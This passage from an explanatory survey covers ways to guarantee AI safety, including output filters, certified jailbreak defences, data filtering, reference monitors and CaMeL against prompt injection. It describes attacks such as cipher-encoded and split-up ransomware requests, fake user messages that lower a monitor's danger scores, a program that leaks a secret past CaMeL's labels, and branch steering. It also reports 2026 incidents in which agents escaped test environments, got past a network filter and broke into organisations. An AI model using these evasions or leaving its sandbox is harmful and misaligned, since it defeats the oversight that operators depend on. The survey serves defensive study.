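Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail even when it has more computing power than the model, if judging the harm takes longer than either can run. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to judge. Software can compare a pump's proposed rate with its ceiling in a single step, so the theorem doesn't apply to that limit. Their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model is therefore too broad, though it does apply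 to harms that are hard to recognise, including many that text can do.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for such a limit in practice in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They gave filters increasingly large budgets for querying several models. The measured rate of harmful outputs fell as the budgets grew, but in every case it levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence of a real limit because they identified harmful outputs by keywords, so a harmless answer containing one of those words could keep the measured rate above zero whatever the filter did.

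### Disguised answers and divided tasks

Glukhov and colleagues reach an impossibility result that holds for finite outputs and for any filter, however strong. They assume that a model can apply any cipher a user describes, and that a text is forbidden if its reader can decode it into something forbidden. For any forbidden text, there is a cipher that turns it into a given permitted sentence, such as "The ward is quiet tonight". The filter has no information about which ciphers the user knows, so it can't rule out that the sentence encodes the forbidden text. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the filter must either block everything or pass everything.

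This is consistent with Amer and colleagues' finding that an exact guard always exists for outputs of limited length, because their policy is a fixed set of texts. Here, whether a text is permitted can depend on who reads it.

The assumption about ciphers is a strong one. A cipher that turned a page of weapon instructions into "The ward is quiet tonight" would have to contain most of those instructions, so a user who could describe it would learn little from the answer. Users can describe ordinary ciphers without knowing the answer in advance, but the output usually looks like gibberish. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers would have to use ordinary ciphers. Even so, they got GPT-4-turbo to give unsafe encrypted answers that other models didn't identify as harmful. A developer could block every output that the filter can't read, but this would also block some legitimate work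 with encoded data.

Their other argument, which also appears in the earlier *LLM Censorship* (2023), doesn't depend on a cipher. A user can split a forbidden task into permitted parts, which they call a mosaic attack. For example, someone who wants ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, can ask for each of its functions in a separate conversation. A function that encrypts a file is ordinary and useful, so the filter lets it through. The attacker then joins the parts himself. He must know which parts he needs and how they fit together, so the attack most helps someone who already has some skill.

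Actions can be split up too. If a payment program rejects transfers above $1,000, an agent can still send $45,000 in 50 transfers of $900. For actions, though, a monitor can prevent this without error by keeping a running total and stopping any transfer that would take it over a daily limit, because the total depends only on actions that pass through the monitor. Similarly, an infusion pump can limit the total dose per hour as well as the rate. This fails if the parts go through different monitors, as when two pumps feed the same vein.

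A running total doesn't work for text, because there is no simple quantity to add up. Even a filter that stored every conversation would have to determine what someone could do with the combined answers, and an attacker could get some of those answers from another company's model. Glukhov and colleagues therefore suggest defining forbidden texts by their form rather than their meaning, and controlling who has access to what, as computer security does.

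### What blocking more can cost

A developer who can't build an exact guard may prefer a sound one that blocks too much. At the extreme, such a guard would forbid the program to run. Schneider points out that a monitor with a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but that the extra strictness can have serious drawbacks.

Amer and colleagues argue that a guard can endanger people as well as inconvenience them, because it may block a warning or a remedy. For instance, a classifier that blocks every text about tampering with infusion pumps might also block the instructions a hospital engineer needs to find a pump that someone has tampered with. Users see only what the guard lets through, so they may never learn that it blocked something they need.

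Suppose a developer promises a guard that blocks every forbidden text and never withholds a permitted text whose absence could hurt someone. If any permitted text could be vital in this way, the guard must pass every permitted text and block every forbidden one. No guard can do this when the policy is undecidable and the generator can produce every text.

That promise is very demanding, and a weaker one may be possible. Several texts can meet the same need, so the guard might have to pass only one of them, and the engineer can also phone the manufacturer. Amer and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have found a filter that has withheld vital information. Their argument shows only that a developer can't assume that blocking more is always safer. Likewise, a monitor that stops a pump's motor whenever a reading looks odd will prevent some overdoses, but it may also cut off a drug that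 is keeping the patient's blood pressure up.

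## Guarantees about the model itself

If no filter around a model can be perfect, a developer might try to prove that the model itself will refuse. The proof would have to cover every prompt, including those no one has tested. Engineers can already prove such claims about small neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and, in many designs, replaces a negative total with zero.

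### Passing a range through a small network

Suppose a tiny network sets an infusion pump's rate $y$ from one sensor reading $x$, using two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x-2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x-3), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

An engineer wants to prove that the rate never exceeds 4 for any reading between 4 and 6. She can't test every reading, because there are infinitely many, but she can pass the whole range through the network at once. If $x$ lies between 4 and 6, then $h_1$ lies between 2 and 4, and $h_2$ between 1 and 3. So $y$ is at most the largest $h_1$ minus the smallest $h_2$, which is $4-1=3$, and at least $2-3=-1$. This proves that the rate can't exceed 3, which is below her limit of 4.

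If the ceiling were 2, the same calculation could not prove the pump safe, even though it is. For every reading above 3, the rate is $(x-2)-(x-3)=1$. The calculated maximum of 3 combines $h_1=4$, which requires a reading of 6, with $h_2=1$, which requires a reading of 4. The method is sound because the true rate always lies inside the calculated range, but that range can be much too wide.

She can tighten it by splitting the readings into 4 to 5 and 5 to 6. Each half gives a rate between 0 and 2, which proves the lower ceiling. But if a network has 100 inputs, splitting each range in half produces $2^{100}$ cases. Bounds can also get looser with each layer. Here, a range 2 units wide became one 4 units wide. If every layer doubled the width, 30 layers would multiply it by about a billion, and the result would prove nothing useful. Better methods track how the neurons depend on each other,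 but take more computation.

In 2023, Bensalem and colleagues found that methods for verifying neural networks could handle either a limited number of neurons or a limited number of varying inputs. They thought these methods were unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of neurons.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to state what to prove. The engineer could describe her inputs as "between 4 and 6", but the prompts that ask for a lethal dose don't form a range of numbers. No one has a formula that defines a harmful answer either, and for some policies, no algorithm can decide whether they have been followed. Researchers have therefore proved narrower claims about language models.

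### Certificates for altered prompts

One narrower claim is that an attacker can't hide a harmful request from a filter by adding text to the request. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer could search for strings of about 20 tokens, usually gibberish, that made models comply with harmful requests when added to the end. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) responded in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* with erase-and-check, which they describe as the first defence against such prompts with a provable guarantee.

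The procedure needs a safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, up to a maximum of $d$, and runs the filter again after each erasure. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt. Suppose the filter flags "set the morphine to a lethal rate", and an attacker adds 15 tokens of gibberish to the end. After 15 erasures, the original request reappears and the filter flags it. This works for every possible ending of up to $d$ tokens.

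The certificate therefore depends only on how well the filter performs without an attack. A version of Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts, so erase-and-check is guaranteed to catch at least 92% of them, whatever short ending an attacker adds. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, caught all 120 prompts in its test. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.5% on new prompts of the same kind.

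An attacker can also insert text elsewhere, and the number of versions to check then grows quickly:

| Added text | Versions to check, for a prompt of $n$ tokens | Example with $n=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| One block at the end | About $d$ | 20 for a block of up to 20 tokens |
| One block anywhere | About $nd$ | 2,000 for a block of up to 20 tokens |
| Separate tokens anywhere | The number of ways to choose up to $d$ of the $n$ tokens | 1.3 billion for up to 6 tokens |

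In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds when the limit was 2 tokens and 28 seconds when it was 6. Each extra version also increases the risk that the filter flags a harmless prompt by mistake. With endings of up to 20 tokens, the filter passed about 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. Checking a random 30% of the versions still caught more than 90% of the attacks tested, but doing so no longer provides the certificate.

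The guarantee is real but covers little of what attackers do now. It applies only when the prompt contains, word for word, a request the filter would have flagged. If someone instead writes "enough that he won't wake up", erasing tokens won't uncover a flagged request because the prompt never contained one. The guarantee also doesn't cover a role-play story of several hundred tokens, which is far longer than the limit on added text.

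Later work has tried to adapt randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition. The software adds random noise to a picture many times and takes a majority vote over the network's classifications. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size can reverse the result. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that this doesn't carry over directly to language, because tokens are separate items. The token "morphine" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel's brightness can.

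A defence called SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in the prompt and combines the model's answers. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption, that after that many changes the jailbreak fails with at least a stated probability, which it estimates from known attacks. A certificate based on measurements of known attacks is weaker than Kumar and colleagues' narrow one, because a new kind of jailbreak may survive the random changes better. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general.

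### How likely is a forbidden answer?

Most language models have some chance of giving any possible answer, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero whenever the temperature is above zero. Software can cut off unlikely tokens, and rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero, but neither depends on whether the answer is harmful. It is therefore more useful to ask how likely an answer is than whether the model can give it.

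The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for each possible next token. The tree is too large to search completely, but the probability of each harmful answer found can be calculated exactly, and the sum of these probabilities is a proven minimum for the total probability of a harmful answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) guide the search with a pattern of activity inside the model that tends to accompany harmful answers. The minimum is valid even if the pattern misleads the search, because the sum includes only harmful answers that were found.

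They tried this on small open models with a budget of 1,000 tokens per test. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer, so it could show only that the probability of one was between zero and an upper limit of 4% to 28%. The guided search usually proved a minimum probability above zero, at best about one in a million and often far smaller. In most of these tests, "harmful" meant that an answer contained a word from a short list. A minimum can show that a model is unsafe, but a hospital needs an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer.

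*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer breaks a rule. The program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each finished one against the rule. Suppose the compliant answers found so far have a total probability of 80%, and the violations 5%. The remaining 15% could turn out to be compliant or not, so the true chance of a violation is between 5% and 20%. The bounds are valid whenever the program stops, and they tighten as it checks more answers.

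Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, many times larger than the interval method could handle. They wrapped requests in jailbreak instructions and checked the answers for leaked email addresses, insecure code or toxic language, using 300 prompts for each. The program classified a prompt as safe if it could prove that the chance of a violation was at most 10%. For toxic language, it proved 142 prompts safe and 54 risky for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and left the rest undecided. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it proved one safe and 279 risky.

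A 10% failure rate is the boundary of SIL 1, the weakest level for industrial safety functions. A much stricter limit would need much tighter bounds. In the toxicity test, the upper and lower bounds were on average about 20 to 40 percentage points apart, depending on the model, even though answers were at most 32 tokens long. Longer answers have far more branches. Each result also covers only one exact prompt, sampled at temperature 1, and takes about two minutes to calculate.

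These tools are more useful for finding weak refusals than for certifying strong ones. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that gave no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests at temperature zero. The underlying probability of a harmful answer still differed between models by a factor of about 100. Wadhwa and colleagues also studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, looking at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, the final answer had a proven chance of more than 10% of failing the check, which a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

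For the infusion pump, the bounds could be much tighter, because a proposed rate is only a few tokens long and the rule that it must not exceed a ceiling is exact. But then the hospital may as well check the rate in software, which takes one step and works for every prompt.

### Proving the plan instead of the network

Dalrymple and colleagues call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It avoids having to verify a huge network because the guarantee applies to a whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI. If a program checks each plan before it is carried out, nobody has to prove that the model will always propose good ones.

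The approach has three parts: a mathematical world model of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces evidence that, according to the world model, the actions meet the specification. The evidence can be a proof, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate with more computing time.

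A simple world model for the pump might describe how the concentration $c$ of a drug in the blood changes:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{r}{V} - kc$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which the pump delivers the drug, $V$ is the volume it spreads through, and $k$ is the fraction that the body removes each hour. Suppose the specification requires the concentration $c$ to stay at or below 2 milligrams per litre, and that in the world model $V$ is at least 10 litres and $k$ is at least 0.1. If $r$ is at most 2 milligrams an hour, the pump adds at most 0.2 milligrams per litre each hour. When the concentration reaches 2 milligrams per litre, the body removes at least 0.2 each hour, so the concentration can't rise any further. The verifier only has to check that the proposed rate is no more than 2 milligrams an hour, however the AI model arrived at it.

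In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple, argued that the only way to guarantee control of AI with general abilities at or above human level is to build systems that provably meet human requirements. A proof holds however clever the system is, whereas a clever system might find a weakness that testers missed. Finding proofs is hard, but they expected AI to do much of that work soon. The AI that finds a proof need not be trustworthy, because a small, simple program can check each step. They also hoped that researchers could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

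Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that such proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only as far as the model describes it correctly. He doubted that anyone could model or measure the world well enough to rule out the most serious threats from AI. In the pump example, if the patient's kidneys fail and $k$ drops to 0.05, a rate of 2 milligrams an hour will push the concentration towards 4 milligrams per litre, twice the limit. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about $k$ no longer holds.

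Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer. They call for a world model that covers all relevant effects and, where feasible, overestimates the danger, and their framework allows for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The hospital could assume a value of $k$ low enough for a patient with failing kidneys, but this would lower the ceiling for everyone and might leave some patients undertreated. Models also don't have to be perfect to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

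Bridges are an encouraging example, but systems that involve people are harder to model because people look for weaknesses in the theory and change their behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that road tests of self-driving cars can become misleading if human drivers grow more aggressive around the cars. The same change would invalidate a world model based on the assumption that drivers are polite. Dickson's objection is therefore weakest for a motor or a tank, where a few well-understood quantities determine the harm, and strongest where harm depends on what people choose to do. A specification for "never take an action that harms a person" would need formal definitions of harm and of causing it. Dalrymple and colleagues say that proposals exist but that neither term is easy to define in general.

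Dalrymple was working at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which set up a research programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop this approach. Even if the approach works for machines, it offers much less protection against harm caused by information, because a world model for a chatbot would have to predict what each reader will do with an answer.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't reveal what it never learned and can't work out. Developers can therefore try to filter dangerous material out of the text used in pretraining, the main stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on the full collection.

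Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two listed terms associated with biological threats, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. An optional second stage used a classifier to return the harmless documents to the training data. The strictest version skipped this stage and removed everything flagged. A phrase filter this crude would annoy users if it blocked their requests, but here a false match only removes some training text. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

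The researchers tested the models' knowledge of topics such as virology, as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They had to choose the questions carefully, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test. On a harder version that didn't show the options together, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

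The researchers then attacked the models as someone who had downloaded the weights might, by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those methods but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

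This resistance is strong compared with that of trained refusal, which anyone with the weights can remove cheaply, but it is not a guarantee. Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a few hundred steps can also run several thousand more. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the 24,453 documents they used came from a project that cost over $200,000. They also warn that stronger attacks might succeed where theirs failed. The models they tested were small and had not been trained as chatbots.

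Filtering also fails if someone supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered ones. Adding one of the suppression methods made it harder for a model to use such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

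This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A program outside the model can then refuse the tool call that fetches that knowledge, which is impossible for knowledge in the weights. The block doesn't help if the same material is on the public web, though a person who can find it there may not need the model.

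Keeping specific knowledge out of a model may be easier when the model is larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. This reduced medical knowledge by the same amount with less damage to other knowledge, and token filtering worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as if they had been trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

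Filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does little against general tendencies such as insulting people or trying to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on rare facts. Filtering also can't remove knowledge that a model needs for its job. A hospital could use a model that knows nothing about making pathogens, but one that proposes morphine rates has to know what rates are safe, and therefore roughly what would be unsafe.

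## Software limits outside the model

A hospital's model may need to know which drug rates are unsafe, but it doesn't need the power to set them. The hospital can leave the final decision to a separate program. Computer security has used this idea since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to steal files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The report sets three requirements:

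- The monitor checks every access, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own part of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to check completely. Test teams had also broken into it several times. Anderson pointed out that a team's failure to break in would show only that the system's security was unknown.

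### Applying the requirements to an agent

Any text an AI agent reads, including text written by strangers, may change what it does. To check every access, the monitor has to be the agent's only route to its tools. An agent that holds the password to a hospital database can query it directly, so the monitor should keep the password and make the approved queries itself. Tools that run arbitrary commands are hard to monitor, since a single command can send a message, delete a file and change a setting.

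To prevent tampering, the monitor should run where the agent can't edit its files, preferably on a separate machine. But if the monitor relies on a language model's judgement, an attacker can influence it with text alone. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a system that used a language model to score the danger of each tool call out of 10 and held any call that scored 3 or higher until a person decided whether to allow it. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score fell below the threshold.

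A language model with billions of weights can't serve as a reference monitor, however well it scores in tests, because nobody can check it completely. The pump's ceiling check needs only a few lines of code, but an email agent needs a more complicated monitor, because whether a message should go out depends on where its contents and the recipient's address came from.

### How CaMeL handles an email

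CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks where information came from. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting. CaMeL does this in five steps:

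1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program: fetch the email, ask the quarantined model for Bob's address, and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs this program, fetches the email and labels its text as untrusted. The privileged model never sees the text.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
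4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from untrusted text.
5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a rule that the recipient must be trusted. If the address isn't one the user has approved, it asks the user.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail to an attacker. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for sending mail. The program can't forward anything either, because the privileged model wrote it before anyone opened the email. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address, but CaMeL's rule on recipients catches this. But the rule can't distinguish Bob's real address from the attacker's, because both come from the same email. If neither is on the approved list, the user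 has to decide.

Labels can also record who may read a value. In the kind of tracking that Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a value made from two others may go only to people who may read both:

$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ann and Bob may read a report, and Bob and Carla may read a patient's record, only Bob may read a summary of both documents. The interpreter can block sending that summary to Ann, whatever the models output.

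CaMeL's protection assumes that the user's own request is honest. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker can trick a user into passing on a harmful prompt. They also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to the user, who might follow it.

### What the separation costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, with attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report 77% in their revised paper, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

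Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run in which CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. Its developers had adapted CaMeL's code for the comparison, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands report that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its rules switched on. CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did with an undefended agent.

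CaMeL fails some tasks mainly because the privileged model has to write the whole program without access to the data. If a user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the steps are in the untrusted text, so the privileged model can't plan them. FIDES, the related design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the planning model read such text but restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

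More capable models seem to cope better with planning without seeing the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on industrial tasks, using CaMeL's separation of the two models without added rules. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

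Planning is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because the privileged model has to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write plans with a branch for each possibility. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo, and agents using strong commercial models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

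Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overstate how much protection hinders an agent, because the protected agent has to finish its work without help while the unprotected one may do anything. In practice, companies often require a person to approve an unprotected agent's important actions. In the researchers' tests, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks, because the agent needed approval only for actions that broke a rule.

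In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL helps that model. The better reason to trust CaMeL is that its design doesn't depend on the quarantined model recognising an attack.

### Gaps in the tracking

That design still has to work as intended. Garby and colleagues show how a program could leak a secret past CaMeL's labels. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and this program runs:

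```
high = True
flag = True
if balance > 10000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    high = False
if high:
    send_email(stranger, "over 10,000")
```

If the balance is above 10,000, the interpreter sets `flag` to false and labels it secret. It then skips the line that would change `high`, so `high` stays true and is not labeled secret. The final test therefore appears to use only public information, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `high` becomes false and no email goes out. The stranger can tell from this whether the balance is above 10,000. CaMeL doesn't catch the leak because it labels a variable only when a line that changes it runs, and here that line was skipped. An attacker would first have to get these lines into the program, which is difficult if the privileged model never reads the attacker's text.

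Information can also leak outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a rule blocks a program, ordinary code that CaMeL doesn't track lets the agent try again. Whether the rule blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that its labels catch all such flows, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. A computer checked the proofs, which also cover the interpreter that runs the agent. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its rules. The theorem covers how labels spread, but a developer can still choose the wrong rules or override a label.

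CaMeL also applies its rules one tool call at a time, so an agent can do a lot of work before it reaches a forbidden step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before it starts. It maps every order in which the steps could run and searches for one that breaks a rule. It can reject a plan that might open an incident ticket without ever closing it, whereas a monitor that can only stop a program can't make it close the ticket. The closing step may still fail when the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* also assumes that loops could repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

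### Making some outputs unreachable

Developers can also restrict what a model is able to write. In constrained decoding, a program works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a permitted text. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token $a$ is:

$$p'(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} p(b)}$$

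Suppose a pump accepts only rates from 0.0 to 4.9, and a program restricts the model's output to that format. The model can't write "50" or "as fast as possible", however cleverly someone words the request. This holds as long as the program has no bugs and an attacker can't bypass it. But it guarantees only the form of the output, so the model can still choose 4.9 for a child who needs 0.3.

A badly designed format can also make refusal impossible. Suppose the model gives 99.9% of its probability to the opening of a refusal and 0.1% to digits. If the format allows only digits, constrained decoding multiplies their probabilities by 1,000, and the model outputs a rate when it would almost certainly have refused. The format should include an option such as "no rate". The pump should also check each rate it receives, because commands may come from software that doesn't use constrained decoding.

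### A simple controller in reserve

Blocking a bad command may not be enough if a machine has to keep working. In runtime assurance, a complex controller normally runs the machine, and a small program switches to a simpler, verified controller when the machine is close to becoming unsafe. The program has to switch early enough for the simpler controller to keep the machine safe. The Simplex architecture in control engineering is a well-known example.

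Under the earlier calculation's assumptions about the patient, an infusion pump running at 2 milligrams an hour can't push the drug's concentration above 2 milligrams per litre, so a pump fixed at that rate can be the simple controller. The hospital might let the model use up to 12 milligrams an hour at first so that the drug acts quickly. If the drug spreads through at least 10 litres, that rate raises the concentration by at most 1.2 milligrams per litre each hour, or 0.1 in five minutes. A program that estimates the concentration every five minutes must therefore switch to the simple controller as soon as the estimate exceeds 1.9. If it waited for 2, the concentration could pass the limit before the next check.

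This lets the model use six times the fixed rate without losing the guarantee, and the patient still gets the drug after a switch. The guarantee holds only if the estimate is never too low, which it might be if the patient's kidneys failed.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check returns no result. A fail-closed system blocks the action unless every required check passes. Zabolotnii compared this kind of system with one that adds warning signs into a score and blocks the action if the total is too high. On constructed cases about coding agents, the scoring system let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked, because one serious warning wasn't enough to reach the threshold. The two systems agreed when the threshold was low enough for any single warning to block the action.

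Zabolotnii then had another company's model write 124 new cases without access to the checks. The fail-closed system let through 35 of the 79 actions it should have blocked, because it had no check for those dangers. The cases were artificial, so error rates in real use could be quite different. For a pump, failing closed might mean keeping the previous rate rather than stopping the motor, depending on which is safer for the patient.

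### What a proof of software assumes

A monitor depends on the operating system underneath it. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls access to memory, so a bug there could let an agent rewrite the monitor's rules. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a well-known attempt to rule out such bugs by proof. Klein and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel's code, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires for every possible input. The work took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools.

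The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. Later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proof also assumed that the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. If a faulty memory chip changes a stored permission, a correct kernel will enforce the wrong permission. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so they can bypass the kernel unless other hardware restricts them.

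Configuration matters just as much. Later proofs showed that seL4 stops a program from changing data it has no permission to change, but the system's builder sets the permissions. If an engineer gives the agent permission to write to the monitor's memory, seL4 will allow the writes, and the proof will still be valid. Anderson's reference monitor had similar limits, since it assumed working hardware, reliable identification of users and physical protection of the machine.

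### Routes that nobody covered

Several agents left their test environments between July and September 2026. OpenAI reported that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also reported that in September another agent got past a filter on internet name lookups and reached an outside chatbot. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had misconfigured.

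A filter that blocks known routes will miss any that its designer didn't think of. Blocking all connections except the few that the agent needs is safer, as is using a machine with no network connection. Even an allowed connection can leak information. In an example from Tallam and Miller, an agent reveals a secret number by fetching a harmless web page that many times, and anyone who can read the website's access log learns the number. Each request is permitted, as when a large payment is split into small ones, but a cap on the total number of requests limits how much the agent can reveal.

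### Permitted actions that cause harm together

Franco and Gershenson's claim that safe agents can be unsafe in a group now has a concrete example. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outsider. A coordinating agent treated the records as untrusted data, but it included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request as if a user had written it, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

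Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions to each other separately from untrusted data. They also proved that without such a fix, a hierarchy of agents that can freely pass on results will be vulnerable to some requests if it has a tool that returns untrusted data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with each agent protected separately, and never with the fix. The 0.2% may understate the danger, because the benchmark's attacks came from a test for single agents, and an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

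An attacker can also misuse steps that the plan already contains, without adding any. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code helps, but an attacker may control both.

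Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally. Each is an ordinary permission, but together they let an attacker plant instructions in the content that cause the agent to send them private data. A hospital can prevent this by removing one of the three. For example, one agent could read outside letters while another, which never receives their text, handles patient records.

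### People who stop reading

When a rule can't settle a case, the system often asks a person. Willison warns that people who constantly get such questions may start saying yes to everything, and that even careful people make mistakes when tired. Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged. Since nearly every request an approver sees is harmless, she has little reason to keep reading them.

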